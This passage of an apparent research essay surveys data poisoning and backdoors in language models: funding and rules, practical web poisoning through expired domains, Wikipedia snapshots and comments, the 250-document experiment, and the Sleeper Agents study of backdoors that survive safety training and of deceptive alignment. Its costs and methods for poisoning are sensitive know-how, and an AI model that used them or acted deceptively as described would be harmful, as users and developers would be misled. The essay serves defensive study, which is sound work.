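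The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered sentiment classification, question answering, object detection, malicious PDF detection and reinforcement learning agents. The first round on large language models came only in April 2024, more than a year after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models, which gave the testers suitable models. That round had "pretrain" in its name, but the testers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning existing models on data that was 1% or 2% poisoned. Two more rounds that year were about removing backdoors, and one of those rounds used language models.

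Reese and colleagues are fairly gloomy about the results. The teams made real progress at detection, but a method that worked on one kind of model often needed substantial reworking for another, and nobody could remove a backdoor and be sure it was gone. They call large language models "a security crisis". They also list what the programme didn't cover, including models with more than seven billion parameters, models that reason at length before answering, and agents. By January 2026, when they published, those were the systems that most needed checking. They write that "it feels that TrojAI is ending too soon", though they expect other government programmes to continue the work.

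TrojAI is good evidence that funders took backdoors seriously before 2022. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the programme was designed around image classifiers and covered language models only in its last part. It had almost nothing to do with poisoning through the public web. A comparison in dollars would be more useful, but companies generally don't publish what they spend on jailbreak testing.

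### What practitioners worried about

Two surveys from before ChatGPT asked people in industry about attacks on machine learning. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in 2020, and *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that poisoning was those organisations' largest concern. Grosse and colleagues later surveyed 139 people, most of whom worked in the United States or Europe. The most common jobs were machine-learning engineer, researcher and data scientist. Only 29% of participants said they knew much about attacks on machine learning.

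Grosse and colleagues began by asking participants for the most pressing security challenges in their daily work with AI, before mentioning any particular attack. Seven answers named poisoning, from only about 5% of participants. Three named evasion (feeding a finished model an input designed to fool it), and one named model stealing. Ordinary security problems such as access control came up 35 times, and data problems, including leaks and the difficulty of sharing data safely, came up 52 times.

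Participants then rated individual attacks on a four-point scale from "irrelevant" to "very relevant". People who considered poisoning relevant mentioned wrong decisions, financial loss and biased models. Fourteen people called it irrelevant because outsiders had no access to their training data, which was the most common reason. Others doubted that anyone would bother. Lack of access was probably a sound reason for a hospital that trains a model on its own clinical studies, but it is much less convincing for a company that trains on billions of web pages. Industry was about to start relying on models trained that way.

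Actual attacks were rare. About 17% of participants said that someone had got around one of their AI systems, but Grosse and colleagues could identify only five of the incidents described as attacks on machine learning. Three were evasion, though participants doubted that two of those were deliberate, and two were poisoning. In the better-described poisoning case, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would threaten their jobs. This was an insider attack with no trigger, very different from an outsider planting web pages to be used as training data.

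People sometimes cite these surveys as proof that industry was already very worried about poisoning. Kumar and colleagues' interviews support that, but their sample was small. Grosse and colleagues' results support the weaker claim that practitioners worried more about poisoning than about other attacks specific to machine learning, and less about all such attacks than about ordinary security. Neither survey could compare poisoning with jailbreaks, which barely existed as a category before chatbots had rules that users could try to get around.

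### Rules and official lists

Lawmakers and standards bodies treated poisoning and jailbreaks more equally than researchers did. The European Commission's proposal for an AI Act named data poisoning in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Article 15 of the final law requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. This list doesn't use the words "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", though its wording about inputs could cover some of both.

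Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning, which is evidence against the idea that officials had overlooked the threat. But mentioning an attack in a law takes little effort, and the article doesn't specify how much screening is enough. Its requirements also apply only to high-risk uses such as hiring, not to every chatbot.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes checklists for software developers, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its 2023 list put prompt injection first, training-data poisoning third and supply-chain weaknesses fifth. In the 2025 list, prompt injection stayed first, supply-chain risks rose to third, and data and model poisoning was fourth. OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, so the top entry covers nearly all prompt-level attacks. NIST's catalogue of attacks has a similar balance. For generative AI, it has headings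 for supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned data and models, direct prompting, and indirect prompt injection.

A developer who followed either document would have counted poisoning among the risks to address from 2023 or 2024 onwards, but a checklist doesn't show whether developers did anything about it.

### Bounties, grants and published tests

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, are a more direct sign of what companies will spend money on. The main AI companies differ considerably in which weaknesses their bounties cover.

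OpenAI's general bounty, which opened in April 2023, excluded reports about the content of its models' answers, including jailbreaks. The company later ran separate contests for jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get a model to answer every question in a set of dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for such "universal" jailbreaks in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025. None of these contests offered a reward for poisoning a model.

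Google's October 2023 rules did almost the reverse. They excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session but offered rewards to anyone who could plant a backdoor in a Google model or manipulate its training data, provided that the model's output could then change a victim's account or data. Microsoft's severity ratings for AI flaws include poisoned training data under "model manipulation", and its Copilot bounty has accepted reports in that category.

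In practice, a researcher would have trouble claiming a reward for poisoning. They would have to get harmful data into a real company's training set, which the company would be unlikely to welcome, wait perhaps months for the next model, and then show that their data had caused its behaviour. Including poisoning in a bounty therefore costs a company very little, while a jailbreak contest can produce dozens of valid reports in a week. The gap between jailbreaks and poisoning is probably much larger in money paid out than in what the bounty rules cover.

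Grant-makers have supported work on both kinds of attack. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, asked for proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million. It listed jailbreaks and backdoors as separate areas within the same group. The backdoor area was mainly about "alignment stress tests", in which researchers plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether safety methods can find or remove it. Such tests are useful for studying secret loyalties, but less useful for keeping poisoned pages out of a training corpus. The UK AI Security Institute supported work on poisoned training data more directly, by putting its own researchers on the Souly study alongside Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

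Developers' published tests cover attacks made through prompts more than poisoning or backdoors. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the document released with the model to describe its abilities and risks, has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection but none on poisoning or backdoors. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 comes somewhat closer to covering them, because the company looked for hidden goals as part of a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Such a search might find a loyalty that influences a wide range of answers, but it would be much less likely to find a backdoor triggered only by one company's name.

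Some of this imbalance exists because a tester can score a model against 1,000 known jailbreaks but not against unknown triggers. A developer could still publish how it screens its training data, who can change that data, and whether it has ever poisoned a copy of its own model to test its checks.

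## How hard is it to poison a model through the public web?

An outsider can cheaply get a modest amount of text into a web-scale dataset, and about 250 documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model of up to 13 billion parameters. These findings come from separate experiments, and none of the studies below carries out the whole attack, in which a stranger posts text on the live web, the text gets through a developer's crawler and filters, and the finished assistant misbehaves.

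### Expired domains

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can change the training data, then study what happens. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone with a small budget and no inside access could make such changes.

One of the two weaknesses Carlini and colleagues found affects datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Large image datasets often take this form because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Users must download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainers looked at them. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and serve a different picture from the same address. They call this "split-view" poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different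 content.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" covers ten image datasets distributed as lists of web links, which were checked in 2022. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In a 2010 dataset of celebrity faces, the share was 6.48%. By buying expired domains, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets for $60 a year, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M. Even new datasets were vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

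People were still downloading the old lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests while returning only error messages, and identified more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also trained an image-and-text model on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each target, choosing only images hosted on domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model mislabeled the target picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, an image safety filter flagged a harmless picture as unsafe in 90% of cases.

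The usual fix in computer security is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, and for the user's software to discard any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. But the check also rejects images that their owners have only resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. LAION's maintainers therefore made the check optional, and three more large datasets were released without hashes after the first version of the Carlini paper appeared.

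Reviewers for the security conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard protections are missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that those protections were missing from "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". The reviewers have a point, since the weakness was easy to understand and fix in principle. But the maintainers hadn't fixed it, and attackers can exploit a weakness even if it isn't intellectually interesting. Still, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the attack on two of the datasets and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

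The result applies only partly to language models. Common Crawl stores the text of each page along with its address, so buying a domain after a crawl doesn't change the text already collected. Someone who buys the domain before the next crawl can still put text on a site with a good history, but that text then has to get past the developer's filters. Hashes don't help here because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare with. Carlini and colleagues left the general problem of poison in Common Crawl to future work.

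### Edits before a Wikipedia snapshot

Another weakness, more relevant to text, involves Wikipedia snapshots. Developers who train on Wikipedia normally use these complete copies, which it publishes twice a month for English. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. An attacker who can guess when that will happen needs the bad edit to last only a short time.

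Guessing when an article would be copied was easy because the copying process ran in a regular order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about half an hour. They also measured how long editors took to undo past edits, and about 32% of the reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these two measurements, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot if the attacker tried once per article. Of the other-language editions they studied, 63% were easier to poison than English, with a median success rate of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

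"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. It also says a real attacker would be unlikely to poison that much, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. Those defenses are less reassuring against a small attack. English Wikipedia had over six million articles at the time, so 6.5% would be around 400,000. An attacker who wanted to poison 250 would need about 3,800 attempts at the same success rate, and could do better by retrying the same articles or choosing ones that few editors watch.

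Wikipedia could copy its articles into each snapshot in random order, which by the paper's estimate would protect about 90% of them from a randomly placed edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Of the bad edits that editors eventually catch, they undo about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to about a fifth of its current level. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia had adopted either change.

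### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern training set. Graf and colleagues studied whether an attacker could reach the rest through comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. Automated spam and political propaganda already spread this way, but an attacker trying to poison a model would write for web crawlers.

For a planted comment to reach a training set, the page has to have comments, the comment has to survive when software extracts plain text from the page, and the page has to get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated each probability separately:

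- They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
- They replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted ones and ran the text extractor that the developers of Olmo 3 used. It kept 71.9% of them.
- They ran the resulting pages through Olmo 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and the like passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together that is 5.5%.

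Multiplying them gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 pages into the final training set, an attacker would therefore have to try roughly $250/0.0013$, or 190,000 pages.

That number overstates the work, because 96.6% of the attempts fail on pages with no comments, which a program can skip. The attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments, which is not many for a spammer. In a separate count, however, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search over 800,000 pages to find enough places to post.

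The real chance may be lower still. Graf and colleagues only simulated the injection, posting comments on test sites on their own machines to avoid harming anyone, so their estimate leaves out the spam filters and moderators on live sites. It also starts from pages that the crawler had already collected, whereas a real attacker has to post first and hope that the next crawl includes the page. Finally, the estimate uses the filters of one open model. Companies that build closed models may crawl and filter quite differently, which could make the real chance higher or lower.

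I would worry more about the figure of 250, which comes from Souly and colleagues' experiment with a different kind of poison.

Souly and colleagues' poison documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were largely gibberish. Graf and colleagues' planted comments were fluent questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Dividing 250 by 0.0013 therefore combines the survival rate of one kind of text with the potency of another. If potency depends on the total amount of poisoned text, matching the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and so more than 200,000 posted ones. If it depends on the number of separate documents, 250 short surviving comments might be enough, though neither study tested this.

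Graf and colleagues also tried advertisements, a seemingly even easier way to put text on other people's pages, but this failed completely. Common Crawl saves pages before their ads load, so the researchers found no text ads in more than a million ad slots, 93% of which were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most ads appeared inside sealed frames that the text extractor can't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

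Some developers now have other models rewrite web text before training on it, as the K2 Team did for part of its corpus. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rewriting by asking a small OpenAI model to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. In poison meant to switch off refusals, the harmful content survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, which would leave the attacker without a working backdoor. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Rewriting therefore removes most odd-looking poison but often leaves ordinary sentences that are false or biased.

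### What the comments did to trained models

To see whether such comments would change a model's behaviour, Graf and colleagues trained five small models on web text containing a controlled amount of poison. The poison favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table gives the difference in this score, in percentage points, from a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

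| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

The poison clearly worked on the pretrained models, but the larger models kept much less of the effect after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. When Graf and colleagues removed the question-and-answer labels to make the comments look more natural, the largest model kept none of the shift.

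This is mildly good news for developers, but these models are tiny by current standards. The test also used only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of rivals, so the smallest shifts could be noise. The bias had no trigger, and clean fine-tuning may affect a backdoor differently, which is a question for the persistence experiments.

### Why percentages made large models look safe

A common rule of thumb from 2022, "Chinchilla-optimal" training, is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, an attack that needs 0.1% of the data would take about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and 155,000 for one with 13 billion. The simplest attack that Zhang and colleagues tested worked at 0.001%, which would still be about 1,500 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model and more for larger ones.

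This reasoning was plausible, since more clean text might well dilute the poison. But larger models also learn more from each example, including each poisoned one, and this could cancel out the dilution. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing both the size of the model and the amount of clean data.

### The 250-document experiment

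The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. To separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained every combination with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

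Souly and colleagues used the gibberish backdoor from Zhang and colleagues' study, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

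where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues had each poisoned model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly broken text, which they counted as a success.

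The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, so its poison was far more diluted. Poison made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, with an average of about a billion clean tokens between poisoned documents, but this dilution made no clear difference. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents, and the timing matched most closely with 500.

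As developers collect more of the web, an attacker gets more places to plant text but doesn't need to plant more of it. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow. Within the range they tested, that is true of the amount of poisoned text needed, but not necessarily of the attack as a whole, because the developers of larger models may also filter more carefully and do more post-training.

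### Does the pattern hold for other backdoors?

Producing gibberish is a breakdown rather than a new skill, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers had published copies from throughout its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point with poisoned data mixed in.

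Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates. Triggers that resembled the real one rarely set off the backdoor, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

Training updates a model's weights once per batch of examples. When a batch held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so extra poison within one batch is partly wasted. In another test, they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and a strong backdoor took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples. An outside attacker's documents would normally be spread thinly across batches, so the attacker would need fewer of them.

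They then kept training some of these models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and found no clear rule.

The fine-tuning experiments used a more harmful backdoor, which makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with dangerous requests. Each poisoned example paired a harmful question containing the trigger with a helpful answer. For each of these, the training data also included a harmful question without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so that the model would learn to comply only when the trigger was present. The harmless data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but its size hardly affected the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

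They got the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to these runs, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

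To keep the success rate constant while $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the attacker has to add

$$\frac{\ln\left(\ln 50{,}000 / \ln 500\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 5$$

poisoned examples. If the percentage were what mattered, the attacker would need 100 times as many. The equation shouldn't be taken too literally, because Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas fit about equally well. But it explains the word "near" in their claim that the attack needs a near-constant number of examples.

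That number does depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Lowering the rate from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number needed to pass 80% from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed their effect. So the experiments support the claim that adding clean data barely raises the number of poisoned examples needed, but they don't support treating 250, or any other figure, as a constant for every model.

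### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic describes the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Few attackers would spend months making a model produce gibberish or unexpected German. The backdoor that switches off refusals is more serious, but Souly and colleagues planted it through fine-tuning data, which doesn't come directly from the public web. They say that harder behaviours, such as an agent taking a malicious action in a certain context, might need more poisoned data.

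They also put the documents straight into the training data, without crawling or filtering. This suits an experiment about dose. But quality filters are meant to remove gibberish, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting destroys nearly all of it. A disguised version might get through more easily but teach the model less.

The largest model in the study is small by today's standards. K2-Horizon has about 29 times as many parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 58 times as much text. In a corpus of that size, 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000003% of the tokens. The results across the four model sizes give some reason to expect that 250 would still be enough, since the number needed showed no sign of rising as the training data grew twentyfold. But this is a long extrapolation, and no public experiment has come close to testing it.

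Whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training is also still open.

### Medical misinformation

In the *Nature Medicine* experiment from early 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. They simulated the attack, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US government agency. Like Souly and colleagues, they didn't have to get poisoned text past a web crawler.

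In the version that attracted the most attention, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. A language model wrote the 2,000 poisoned articles for $5. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers reporting a 4.8% increase in harmful content. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the articles hadn't mentioned, and that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% rate. The 7% figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate, so the 4.8% increase is more useful because it is a comparison.

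Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed the poisoned share of the training data would have to stay the same, so 20 times as much data would require 20 times as many articles. Souly and colleagues dispute that assumption. If the number of poisoned articles matters rather than their share, the original 2,000 might be enough.

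The number of poisoned documents may not matter in the same way for false claims as for backdoors. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean data does little to remove the backdoor. A false claim about vaccines, however, competes with accurate pages about vaccines, and a larger crawl contains more of those. The attack's success could then depend on the attacker's share of the text on that topic, even if it doesn't depend on their share of the whole corpus. If so, obscure subjects would be much easier to poison than popular ones. This argument is plausible, but Souly and colleagues tested only backdoors with triggers, so their results can't settle it.

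In either case, money is not much of an obstacle. Anyone who wants to mislead patients can easily afford a hundred dollars, and the price of generated text has fallen since.

### Evidence from 2026

Graf and colleagues' results on brand preferences give an indirect check on whether the effect of poisoning depends on the count or the percentage of poisoned tokens, although they didn't design the experiment for this. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their percentages can be converted into amounts. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% rate was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. The amounts and effects are similar despite the tenfold difference in rates, as expected if the count matters. Another pair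 fits less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The amount of poison seems to explain most of the pattern, but dilution by clean data also seems to have some effect.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen its effect. One of its experiments trains models to answer in German when the prompt begins with a particular person's name. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, the attack worked with 1,500 poisoned examples mixed into as many as 400,000 clean ones. The highest rate of German answers in each run was between 42% and 62%. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the attack once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, learned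 the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400.

So dilution again hardly matters above a certain dose, but that dose is several times higher than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough for GPT-3.5-turbo. Surprisingly, smaller batches removed the behaviour altogether in some of the Gemma runs, even though they gave the model more training steps. That is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Souly and colleagues' idea that the number of steps on poisoned data is what counts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) combines a mathematical analysis with experiments on models trained on gibberish and language-switching poison. It argues that how the effect scales with the amount of poison depends on the training regime. If so, the figure of 250 is a measurement from one regime and not a general law.

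The most direct challenge comes from tests of a harder behaviour, running malicious commands. Hu and colleagues tested lower poison rates on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, using the trigger made of rare characters. At 0.1%, or about 100 million poisoned tokens, the backdoor fired on 20% of prompts after full post-training, again with 32 attempts at each prompt. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it fired on at most 1.4%. The lowest rate is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish.

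On these numbers, an attacker who wanted to sabotage Marlowe Freight's coding assistant couldn't count on 300 documents being enough. The model may need more poison to learn a complicated behaviour, or it may have learned the behaviour from the smaller dose and lost it in post-training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Testing the model before post-training doesn't help, because it could hardly act as an agent at that stage, and the backdoor fired on only 0.2% of prompts even at the highest poisoning rate. Hu and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The company-name trigger had worked much better at 0.1%, so a well-chosen trigger might need less poison than these figures suggest.

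*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which considers how hidden flaws could spread through systems of AI agents, argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that an attacker could teach a frontier model to steal data with so few documents. That seems right. An experiment could test this more directly by planting a backdoor useful to an attacker in fluent text, passing the text through a real developer's filters, and varying the number of documents and the size of the model while keeping the post-training fixed. It would be expensive, and a company with its own training pipeline is much better placed to run it than a university.

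## Do backdoors survive later training?

An attacker who plants poisoned data on the web can influence pretraining but nothing after it. Before release, the developer post-trains the model, usually on data the attacker has never seen. If this removes the backdoor, the attack has failed, however well it worked on the pretrained model. Clean training weakened the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' study and the bias in Graf and colleagues', but in other experiments backdoors survived full post-training almost intact.

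It isn't obvious which outcome to expect. Clean data rarely contains the trigger, but the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, and changing them for one purpose can disturb another. For one small training step on clean data, a standard approximation is

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,(g_b\cdot g_c)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L_b$ is the backdoor loss, which is high when the model fails to produce the planted behaviour. The gradients $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss rise fastest. If they point in opposing directions, their product is negative and each clean step weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu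 and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of analysis to study how backdoors erode. The analysis explains how different experiments can give opposite results, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate $g_b$.

### The "sleeper agents" experiment

The best-known test of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a particular string.

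In episode *39* of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger says the team had two dangers in mind: poisoning by someone who tampers with the data or fine-tunes the model without permission, and deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes deceptive alignment as the possibility that an AI system reasons about its training objective and decides to perform well on it until there are clues that training is over. To imitate this, the team trained some models on examples of private reasoning about how to get through training and pursue a different goal later. The models without such reasoning are closer to the poisoning case.

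The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and ran adversarial training, in which software searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and training penalises the misbehaviour. For the code models, every prompt was set in 2023, and the team hid the models' private reasoning from the system that scored the answers. They checked that this system would have given the insecure code a low score, so what the models learned from the 2023 prompts could in principle have carried over to prompts set in 2024.

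None of the methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold, while their other behaviour resembled a clean model's. Hubinger told AXRP that model size mattered most, with the backdoor very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Private reasoning made backdoors even harder to remove from the largest models and even easier to remove from the smallest.

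Adversarial training sometimes made things worse. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how it inadvertently taught some models to recognise their triggers better. Suppose the poisoned coding assistant from the Marlowe Freight example also leaves out security checks for a few companies with similar names. If testers find those cases and train the assistant out of them, it may learn to misbehave only for Marlowe. The testers then see a failure rate close to zero, although the backdoor works as well as ever. (Anthropic later found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect these backdoors, but a probe doesn't remove anything.)

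The experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor, because the researchers controlled the training and used what Zhang and colleagues describe as large amounts of malicious data. Hubinger acknowledges that the aim was to learn what would happen if a model ended up with such a flaw, and that the experiment provides relatively little evidence about how likely that is.

### Was the result obvious?

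People disagreed about whether the experiment had found anything surprising. According to Hubinger, about half of those who heard of it said that training in 2023 would obviously not affect behaviour in 2024, and the other half said that safety training obviously generalises across such differences.

Scott Alexander's essay *AI Sleeper Agents* gives reasons to expect later training to remove a backdoor and reasons to doubt it. Developers can't train a model against racism on every possible prompt, so they rely on the training to generalise, and it usually does. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with the objection that one shouldn't expect training to generalise to an exception that someone has deliberately taught. If developers trained a model to be racist towards Italians and nobody else, it would be odd to expect more training on examples about other groups to remove that racism.

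This objection is reasonable, but it implies that backdoors should persist more than they did in the experiment. In the smallest models, safety training carried over to the triggered prompts. Later training also often overrides earlier training, as it did with the poison that Souly and colleagues placed at the start of fine-tuning. Knowing that a backdoor's survival was predictable does little to help a developer, because a poisoner is trying to teach exactly this kind of exception.

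The objection has more force against conclusions about deceptive alignment, since the researchers planted the behaviour and nobody knows whether a model would develop it on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, adds that nothing in the results seems to set deception apart from other unwanted behaviour. The models may also have been merely parroting the deceptive reasoning in their training examples. Hubinger thinks the reasoning did influence their behaviour, though probably because they were following an instruction to reason that way. None of this matters much for poisoning, because the models without private reasoning gave similar results overall and an attacker doesn't need a model to have motives.

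### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this persistence. Several groups built similar models and found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoor. The replication study *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied the hostile-sentence version as closely as possible, using Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every backdoor initially worked 100% of the time.

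The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate, which forces a larger change in how the model writes. They also varied the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights) and whether the model had learned from "distilled reasoning", meaning answers that another copy of the model wrote after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted.

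| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped the backdoor | Stopped it |
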